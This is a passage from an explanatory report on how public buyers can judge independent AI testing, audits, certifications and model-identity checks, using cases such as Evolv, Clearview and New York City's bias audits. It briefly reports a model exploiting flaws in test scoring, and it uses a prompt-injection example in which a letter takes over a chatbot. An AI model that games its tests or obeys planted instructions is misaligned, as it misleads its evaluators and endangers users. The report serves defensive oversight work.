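Public records requests exposed Evolv's drafts and Clearview's sales pitch. IPVM could get the drafts because NCS4 belongs to a state university. A private laboratory wouldn't have had to release them, so if Evolv had used one, the public might still know the scanner's published score of 2.84 but not its problem with knives. The other exposures depended on a city auditor with access to police records and government insiders willing to talk to a reporter.

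Some failures leave no records that anyone could request. If a reseller replaces the model behind the benefits chatbot with a cheaper copy, there may be no email about test results and no complaint from an evaluator. Two testers who use the same public questions may never learn that they both missed the same fault. The fifth and seventh assumptions therefore probably fail much more often than the table shows. For hosted AI models, which change every few months, the fifth may well fail as often as the first.

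These failures also come to light only if someone notices the harm. A missed knife gets into the news, but a claimant who is wrongly told she can't get housing support may never learn of the mistake.

### Failures without bad faith

Clearview's first NIST result shows that a buyer can be misled even when nobody cheats. The simplest example is a test of an older version than the one delivered. An integrator might test a chatbot honestly in March, put the result in its bid in May and deliver a system with a newer model in September. Each document would be accurate, but the agency would never receive the system that was tested.

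Testing under the wrong conditions is harder to spot, because even a tester who meets all seven independence assumptions can do it. Evolv's trial took place at a stadium, but half the company's business was with schools, where the FTC said its scanners had mistaken laptops, binders and water bottles for weapons. Clearview's panel used clear portraits, but police often have a blurred picture from a security camera.

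The chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose it answers 90% of questions about a single benefit correctly, but 60% of questions that involve several. If one test question in ten involves several benefits, it scores 87% on the test. If six in ten real claimants ask about several, it answers 72% of them correctly. An agency that bought the chatbot because of its test score would get more than twice as many wrong answers as it expected.

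### Which failures do the most damage

How often an assumption fails is a poor guide to how much the failure matters. The earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, 200 of them bad, can be used to compare the failures roughly. An honest test passes 20 of the bad systems and 760 of the good ones, so 2.6% of the systems that pass are bad. The table shows what might happen if one assumption fails and the others hold, though most of its inputs are guesses.

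| What fails | What happens in the example | Chance that a passing system is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is not the one on sale | The result has no connection with the product | 20% |
| The vendor decides what to test | 160 bad systems pass an easy test | 17.4% |
| The tester can't publish bad news | Half of all failing results become passes | 12.4% |
| The developer has seen the test material | 100 bad systems pass | 11.6% |
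| The tester lacks access or time | 60 bad systems pass | 7.3% |
| The vendor picks and pays the tester, with no other failure | 36 bad systems pass | 4.5% |
| A second tester shares the first one's blind spots | The second test removes no bad systems | 2.6%, instead of 0.3% |

The top row is the least speculative. If a result has no connection with the product, the buyer learns nothing from it, and the chance of buying a bad system stays at 20%, the share of bad systems on offer. Real mismatches are usually less complete, since a new version of a model tends to share many of the old one's faults. The order of the next four rows depends on the guesses. A vendor that changed one question would do less damage than a tester that hid a fatal flaw.

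The figure for payment assumes that payment raises the share of bad systems that pass by eight percentage points, the difference Moore and colleagues found among professional auditors. It covers only a tester's unconscious leniency. Payment did much more harm in Gujarat, where it also gave auditors a reason to invent readings. In Evolv's case, the fee probably mattered less than the scoring sheet and the deleted knife results, but a tester with no sponsor would have had little reason to hand over either.

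A purchasing officer with an hour to review a test report should therefore first find out exactly what the tester examined and who wrote the test. Knowing who paid for the test is mainly useful as a reason to look harder for the other failures.

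## What do audits, accreditation and certificates guarantee?

A company bidding to supply the benefits chatbot will usually submit certificates and audit reports along with its test results. Most of these certificates and reports show that somebody checked how a company or laboratory works. They can all be genuine even if the chatbot gives bad advice, because most of the people who signed them did not have to test the chatbot.

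| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's accreditation certificate | The laboratory is competent to run the tests on its list | Whether it ran them on this product |
| Test report | One version got a certain score under certain conditions | Whether the score is good enough, and how other versions behave |
| Product certificate | The product met the requirements of a named scheme | Anything the scheme doesn't cover |
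| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing AI | How any model or chatbot behaves |
| SOC 2 report | The company's controls over data met set criteria, apart from any exceptions listed | Whether the chatbot's answers are right |
| EU declaration of conformity | The supplier takes responsibility for meeting the law | Whether any outsider checked |
| Audit report on a frontier developer | The developer kept to its safety policies, as far as the auditor could see | Whether the policies are strict enough, and anything the integrator added |

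### Who checks the laboratory

If an accredited laboratory tests the chatbot, an accreditation body has visited it, reviewed its staff and methods, and listed the tests the laboratory is competent to run. Britain has one national accreditation body, UKAS, while the United States has several. These bodies assess one another through an international association, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a laboratory accredited in another.

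The system is thorough but slow, and a frontier model can be released, sold and retired in much less time than inspection bodies are given to move to a new standard. ISO/IEC published a new standard for these bodies on 27 March 2026, and the association allowed three years for the change, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. Accreditation bodies must reassess every accredited inspection body in the world by the end of that period. Until then, an inspector's accreditation may still be based on the 2012 rules.

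The integrator pays the laboratory, and the laboratory pays the accreditation body, so the first independence assumption fails in both relationships. The failure probably does less harm in the second, since an accreditation body with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one.

Accreditation covers only the tests listed in a laboratory's accreditation. A laboratory accredited to test the security of card readers may know nothing about language models. Accreditation bodies normally publish these lists, so a purchasing officer can check in a few minutes whether they include a test like the one in the vendor's file.

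### What the impartiality rules require

Four international standards set the rules for the main kinds of checking body. They have a lot in common because an ISO committee sets compulsory elements on impartiality and confidentiality for standards of this type, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from NATA, Australia's accreditation body. All four require a body to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and to remove or reduce any it finds.

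| Standard and edition | Who it covers | Its main additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) | Testing laboratories | Commercial and financial pressure must not compromise impartiality, but a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify |
| ISO/IEC 17020 (2026) | Inspection bodies | Each body must meet the rules for "Type A" or "Type non-A" independence |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) | Product certifiers | The certifier can't design, make or sell the products it certifies or advise clients on them, and someone who didn't do the evaluation must make the decision |
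| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) | Certifiers of management systems | The certifier can't sell advice on management systems, and must normally wait two years before certifying a client whose internal audits it carried out |

The product certification standard is about to change. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on the final draft of a new edition until 28 October.

A developer's in-house laboratory can be accredited under the laboratory standard and still be a first party, so a buyer who sees "accredited laboratory" in a bid can't assume that an outsider did the testing.

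The inspection standard is more useful here because it separates independent bodies from other inspection bodies. A Type A body must be independent of everyone involved, which under the 2026 edition includes purchasers and regulators. Neither the body nor the company it belongs to may design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects or competing items. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore couldn't have been Type A inspectors when they tested each other's models, and the welfare agency couldn't be a Type A inspector of its own chatbot.

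A Type non-A body can belong to the supplier. It must separate inspection from the supplier's other work, and the same person normally can't both build an item and inspect it. The same body can be Type A for one job and non-A for another, so an agency needs to know which type it was for the job in question. This standard already matters in government purchasing. The US accreditation body ANAB (2026) explains that assessors in the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, which checks contractors' cybersecurity, are expected to meet it.

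Even a Type A inspector may be paid by the company it inspects. NATA quotes the rule that inspectors must not be paid "in a way that influences the results of inspections". This rules out a bonus for passing a company but does little about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found among auditors, because an inspection body can't report a threat to its impartiality that it hasn't noticed.

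Confidentiality rules can also keep bad results from the buyer. An inspection body must treat nearly everything it learns as the client's private information unless the client agrees otherwise or the law requires disclosure. If the integrator hires the inspector and the chatbot fails the inspection, the integrator gets the report and the agency may never learn of the failure. The fourth independence assumption, that the tester may publish bad results, is therefore false by default, even when the inspector follows every rule. An agency can avoid this by hiring the inspector itself or by making the integrator agree in advance to share every report.

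### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover the model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI work. A company must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, decide who is responsible, monitor results and correct problems. The company chooses which of the standard's listed controls it needs and explains its choices.

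The certifier's auditors read the company's policies, interview staff and look at a sample of records. They don't have to test a model against a required score, because the standard doesn't set one. Suppose the integrator decides that its chatbot should answer 80% of benefits questions correctly. It tests the chatbot every month, gets 81%, records the result and reviews the complaints. The integrator could meet the standard even though its chatbot answers almost one question in five incorrectly.

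ISO/IEC (2025) later added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on the general rules in 17021-1 and covers conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge of AI and the scope of each certificate. A binding annex sets out how much time an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win business by offering very quick audits. These rules make the certificate more trustworthy as evidence about management, but it still certifies the company rather than its AI systems.

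Developers, resellers and integrators can all get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but each certificate covers only the company that holds it. A reseller's certificate, for example, is no evidence that the integrator tests its filters. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's offices or products, so an agency should check that it covers the team building the chatbot.

The certificate still has some value, because a company that has to record complaints and act on them is more likely to notice that its answers about housing are wrong. Buyers can reasonably ask for it when choosing an integrator, but it can't replace a test of what the integrator delivers.

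### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the stronger level, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is right in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong.

How much an audit guarantees depends heavily on how much the auditor checks. Suppose the integrator promises to review every complaint but fails to review 5% of them. An auditor who checks 25 complaints at random has a 28% chance of finding no failure (0.95^25). One who checks 60 has a 5% chance. If neither finds a failure, both could truthfully write that they found no evidence of unreviewed complaints, so a buyer needs to know the sample size.

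#### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 reports are common among American software companies. For each report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over its systems and data against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

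A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Type 2 is much better evidence, because a company can write a good password policy the day before a Type 1 audit and ignore it afterward. Both types give an auditor's opinion rather than a certification, so the term "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate. The auditor may also have given a qualified opinion or listed controls that failed, which the agency will discover only by reading the report.

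For the chatbot, the most important detail is often a "carve-out", which lets the integrator exclude its suppliers' controls from its own report. If it excludes the reseller, the report covers how the integrator protects claimants' questions on its own systems but not what happens to those questions on the reseller's machines. The agency would then need the reseller's report as well.

Even a complete set of Type 2 reports would mainly cover security, and a chatbot that keeps claimants' data safe can still give them wrong answers. Given the accusations against Delve, an agency should also look up the audit firm that signed the report.

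### EU notified bodies

The EU's rules for notified bodies are stricter than the general standards in some respects. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the supplier, of the supplier's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they can't offer consultancy that would conflict with their assessments. If a notified body subcontracts work, it needs enough in-house expertise to judge the results. A national authority designates and monitors each body, sometimes with the help of the national accreditation body.

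These duties deal with conflicts of interest better than they deal with shallow checking. For example, TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer that was secretly filling its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits or examine the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland's independence did not protect patients because the fraud was in the product, and the assessors had mainly looked at the system for making it.

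AI Act assessments also start with the supplier's management system and paperwork. Once the duties apply in December 2027, an agency buying a biometric system can check in NANDO, the European Commission's public database, that the notified body's designation covers the AI Act, since a body designated only for products such as toys or lifts can't assess face recognition.

### Four levels for auditing frontier developers

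None of these documents comes from a deep examination of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits that would examine developers in depth. The levels grade how much a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion, which depends on the auditor's time and access and on how much the auditor must accept without checking.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor can conclude |
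|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Retraining or similar access; test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Lower, but the auditor assumes that its samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving it | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined |
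| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The internal workings of all models; any system, decision or employee | Low, though the auditor assumes that its monitoring works | There was no large undisclosed training run and probably no serious concealment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Almost none | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

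Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at level 1. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year but considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, or systems the company never mentioned. Some professions wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR had access to internal records that a level 1 auditor might not see, but the investigation was closer to level 1 than to level 2 because METR spent only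 six days on site and OpenAI controlled the data.

For buyers, level 2 would be a big improvement. The auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests, look for cherry-picked results and check that the model it examined was the one in use. That would address the selective reporting that makes system cards hard to trust. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can.

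An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. A developer may have many versions of a model, including some with different safeguards made for a particular customer, such as a government agency. An auditor who examines only the public version may find it well controlled and know nothing about the agency's version. Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe product. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may behave differently once an integrator connects it to a search tool and a case database.

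The levels are a proposal, so a vendor that advertises "level 2 assurance" hasn't necessarily met any official standard. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test AI, audit it or campaign for audits, so they could gain from more auditing. But they openly say that level 1 can establish little, which makes the scheme more believable.

### New York City's compulsory audits

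Any of these schemes could be well designed and still work badly in practice. New York City was the first place in the world to make AI bias audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

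*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can skip the audit if it concludes that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than any other factor, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true.

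#### What the audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (2025) examines all 116 audits that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could find up to November 2024, which appeared in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list.

The main figure in each audit is an "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (40% ÷ 50%). US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

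Many of the published ratios were also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, auditors lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above and nobody recorded their sex. If they were all women, the ratio for women would fall to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1.2 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

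The law allows auditors to use invented test data if there aren't enough real applicants, and 16% of the reports used such data. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results were unrelated to how the tool treats people. Auditors can also pool data from several employers. An employer can therefore legally publish an audit with little or no data from its own hiring, in which case the fifth independence assumption fails.

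One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Employers may have dropped tools that failed, so the lack of published failures doesn't by itself prove that the auditor was lenient. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data so that others can check the counts.

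Many of these faults come from the rules themselves, which are loose enough that an auditor could follow them and still do almost useless work. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city also didn't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

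#### What the city missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

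The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

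### Illinois and its frontier audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to have independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, redacted if necessary, along with a summary.

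The developer chooses the auditor and can rehire it every year. The law requires "demonstrated competence" but no accreditation. Auditors get the materials they reasonably need, although the developer may restrict note-taking and make them read documents on its premises. The developer can also redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted version.

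The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's duties, which include writing a safety framework and following it. As in California, each company sets its own thresholds, so one with very lenient thresholds could still get a clean report. The framework also deals only with catastrophic risk, so the audit won't cover errors in benefits advice. An agency could still learn something useful from the audit, such as whether the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

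Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet whether Illinois will enforce its law better than New York City enforced its own.

### No standard test to audit against

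Auditors of company accounts can check them against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have much less to work with. The first attempt to help by NIST, the US standards institute, is *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which is only an outline of a standard and was open for comment until 12 September 2025. NIST planned to develop it into a full draft for the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. The committee could then propose the draft as an international standard, but it might change considerably before other countries agreed to it.

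The outline would define terms and help organisations choose tests that suit their purposes. It avoids prescribing test methods because NIST thinks they are changing too fast. Its definition of "validation" is useful for buyers. Validation means checking that a product suits its intended use, which requires knowing the use and the users. The benefits chatbot's developer can't do this because it doesn't know the agency's claimants. NIST also warns that many AI test results are only probabilities, and that results can go out of date as systems and their surroundings change.

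NIST is probably right that a detailed standard would soon be obsolete. But without one, an auditor who checks whether a company "tested its model properly" has to decide what "properly" means, and the company can hire a different auditor if it dislikes the answer.

### Box-ticking and a board to oversee auditors

Critics of compulsory auditing argue that it creates a market for the cheapest report that meets the legal requirements. New York City is strong evidence for this. Employers had to have an audit, but it didn't have to use real data or produce a good result, and some auditors supplied no more than the law required. Bad audits can also do harm if they reassure people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free from bias, but as far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of the audit didn't even report how many applicants were in each group.

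Brundage and colleagues also worry that frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit board like the PCAOB in company accounting. The government would have final approval over the board's standards. They also want companies, insurers and charities to fund public assessments of how good AI audits are.

The comptroller's review supports the idea, because a second group read the same 32 audits and found at least 17 times as many problems. The published audits contained enough information to reveal these problems, but the city's staff hadn't looked closely. A board with specialist staff and no other duties would be more likely to notice such problems. It could also stop developers from replacing a strict auditor with a careless one, because the careless one would risk losing its accreditation.

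A board would have its own problems. If government has the final say over its standards, politicians could weaken them, just as they can influence the government's own testers. A board might also hesitate to ban an auditor because there are so few qualified frontier auditors. And legal powers alone don't produce careful checking, since New York City already had an overseer that could have acted on bad audits.

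Despite these problems, a board is worth having if it repeats part of the auditors' work. A board that only read audit reports would have caught the missing figures in New York City, but it wouldn't catch an auditor that accepted a developer's false claim to have run a test. To catch that, the board's staff would need the same access to the developer as the auditor had, and the Illinois law gives that access only to the auditor.

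## How can a buyer show that a test result belongs to the system it is buying?

A good test or audit helps the welfare agency only if it covers the system that claimants will use. If the agency has the model's files, it can easily and almost conclusively check that a tester examined the same files. Most frontier developers don't hand over those files, so the agency usually has to rely on signed statements from the host and statistical comparisons of the model's answers. None of these methods shows whether the test was good.

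### One result on its way to the agency

Suppose the developer tests whether instructions hidden in an uploaded letter can take over its model. Of 1,000 attempts, 40 succeed, so the developer reports in its system card that the model resists 96% of attacks. It doesn't mention that its own filter was on during the test, or that it changed the model again before releasing it.

The cloud reseller copies the 96% onto its product page. But it runs the released model at lower precision and without the developer's filter, and nobody has tested that configuration.

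The integrator saves money by choosing a smaller model from the same family. In its bid, it quotes 96% for the whole family without saying that the figure applies to a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^15).

A few months after the agency signs the contract, the reseller starts serving a newer version under the same model name. The agency still has the 96% in its files, but that result came from a different model with a different filter. Every company copied the number correctly, but it became misleading because they didn't pass on the details of the test with it.

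### The record that should travel with a result

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers most of what such a record needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), a group of government institutes, also recommends that testers record which provider served the model and the exact version of the test code. Its blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the tester's conflicts of interest. The table combines this advice and applies it to the test of hidden instructions.

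| Item | What the record should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the test is meant to support, such as "the chatbot withstands an attacker who uploads 15 letters" |
| Model | The exact version, not just the product name |
| Host | Who ran the model, at what precision, and how much text it accepted |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness and standing instructions |
| Surrounding software | The search tool, letter reader and filters, each with its version |
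| Test set | Where the letters came from, how the tester scored the answers, and the version of the test code |
| Effort | Attempts, time and money allowed |
| Result | Successes, attempts and margin of error |
| Checks | Whether the model recognised the test, refused tasks or exploited a flaw in the scoring |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and what other business they have with the suppliers |
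| Date and runs | When each run took place, including practice runs and abandoned ones |
| Conditions of validity | Which changes would make the result out of date |

The software around a model and the effort the model is allowed can change a score as much as a new model can. OpenAI cites hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. Checking the results matters just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

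A margin of error helps keep a buyer from reading too much into a small difference between scores. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

OpenAI wants reports to include these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception that a developer could use to leave out almost anything. The AAIMES Network proposes a better approach, in which testers share less with the public and more with trusted bodies such as governments, under suitable controls. An agency can reasonably ask for the fuller version, especially since public reports often omit basic settings.

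Testers also need a common format so that a computer can compare their records. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the format's four blocks, which cover who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. Contributors can leave fields blank, which makes sense for collecting old results, but a buyer should insist on complete entries.

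### Hashes and signed statements

Anyone along the supply chain can edit an ordinary record, but a hash and a digital signature make such edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model:

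1. The developer's program calculates a hash for every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The program lists these hashes and signs the list with the developer's secret key.
3. The recipient calculates the hashes again and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

Signing a model and checking its signature take one command each. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

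A tester can sign a result in much the same way. The signed statement, which a computer can check, is called an attestation. An open framework for such statements about software, called in-toto, is still under development. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that each in-toto statement names its subject, the type of claim and the claim itself. For a test result, the subject would be the model's hash. The in-toto format for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings.

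If the integrator deletes a failed test from the statement, the signature no longer matches. If it attaches the statement to a smaller model, the hash no longer matches. The integrator can still withhold the whole statement, so the agency has to know which statements to expect.

The main weakness is that the agency can't calculate the hash of a model on somebody else's computer, so it has to take the reseller's word for which files are running. In a draft sent to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes that hosts sign each deployment and answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes signatures that follow a request and its answer through several companies. Under either scheme, a dishonest reseller could sign an answer that came from the wrong model, but the agency could use the signature in court as evidence of a false statement.

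A buyer also can't tell from a hash how the developer made the model. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for AI models, because repeating the training wouldn't produce an identical file. A model with a hidden fault can therefore still have a valid signature.

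### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of a system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that writes the list automatically during training, adds hashes of the model, data and scores, and signs the list.

For the chatbot, the tester could attach the bill of materials from the day of the test, and the agency could compare it with the one delivered with the system. If the letter filter was version 2.1 in the test and is version 2.3 now, the agency knows it needs to recheck the result for hidden instructions. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the agency can also use these lists to find every system that contains that library.

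Most of the work is in keeping the list current, and build software can do much of that. The list covers only what a system contains. *Agentic process evidence* notes that such a list doesn't record how someone made a change or whether anyone reviewed it. Two chatbots with the same parts can behave very differently if their standing instructions differ, so the agency should ask for a hash of those instructions as well. The hosted model will probably appear on the list only as a name supplied by the reseller.

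### Checking which model an interface serves

An agency that can't see a model's files can still study the model's answers. Comparing single answers can't identify the model, because it can answer the same question differently each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this happens even with the randomness setting at zero. Benchmark scores are also a weak check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that they can miss a lower-precision copy, or a substitute model that handles only some requests.

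#### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two whole sets of answers. One set, A, comes from a copy of the model that the buyer trusts, and the other, B, comes from the interface under suspicion. For each prompt, a program counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates:

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

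Suppose that, on average, two answers from the same set agree at 14 positions, while an answer from set A and one from set B agree at 11. Then D = 14 + 14 − 22 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero.

Chance alone can also push D above zero, so the next step is a permutation test. The program pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this, for example, 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the buyer can conclude that the two sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

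The test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 commercial interfaces for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have.

That result is over two years old and covers only openly released models, so it isn't an estimate of how often resellers alter models today. The test also doesn't show why two sources differ. A provider may have lowered the model's precision, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, and some of these changes do little harm.

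The worst recent figures on model identity come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 interfaces sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own interface but only about 37% through the resellers' interfaces. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so its failure rate doesn't apply to an agency that buys from an established cloud company. But Zhang and colleagues also found 187 research papers that had used unofficial resellers, so the published results an agency relies on could come from a different model than the one named in the paper.

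#### Newer tests

A dishonest host could save money by sending some requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to detect such partial swaps. *AgentProv* (2026) extends two-sample testing to agents by comparing how often they choose each tool.

Honest hosts make this harder, because they also use different settings and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for that. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer from the interface would be if that model had written it:

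z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The auditor next adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the answers as a group look normal. This corrects for most honest differences, because they affect all the answers. Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on many honest set-ups.

One check takes 200 requests and two to eight minutes on a graphics chip, and costs less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a host swapped 10% of the answers, the check caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the trials with short answers, the company also adapted the rank-based test and the test from Gao and colleagues to tolerate honest variation. Neither adapted test caught any 10% swaps.

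But API-TAIL did badly in a case that matters a lot to buyers, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. In tests with ordinary user settings, it caught none of the 10% swaps and only 7% of the 25% swaps. It also accepts some lower-precision copies as legitimate, so an agency that bought full precision would need another test to detect them.

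#### Models that nobody outside can run

API-TAIL and the rank-based test need a copy of the claimed model, which rules them out for most frontier models. The two-sample test needs only the model's answers, so an agency could use it to compare the reseller's interface with the developer's own, with the same settings on both. This wouldn't show that either interface still serves the version the tester examined.

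It would be better for the tester to save reference answers on the day of the test, perhaps ten to each of 25 prompts, and give them to the agency with the result. The agency could then use the two-sample test at any time to compare them with new answers from the reseller's interface. The prompts would have to stay secret, or a dishonest host could send only those prompts to the tested model. The integrator would also have to give the agency direct access to the hosted model, because the chatbot's instructions and rulebook change the answers.

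### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to build a test in which the developer and the tester don't need to trust each other:

1. The sealed area starts from published software, and both sides check its signature.
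2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions and scoring program. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The hardware runs the test and releases only the final score.
4. It signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and publishes the statement in a public log.
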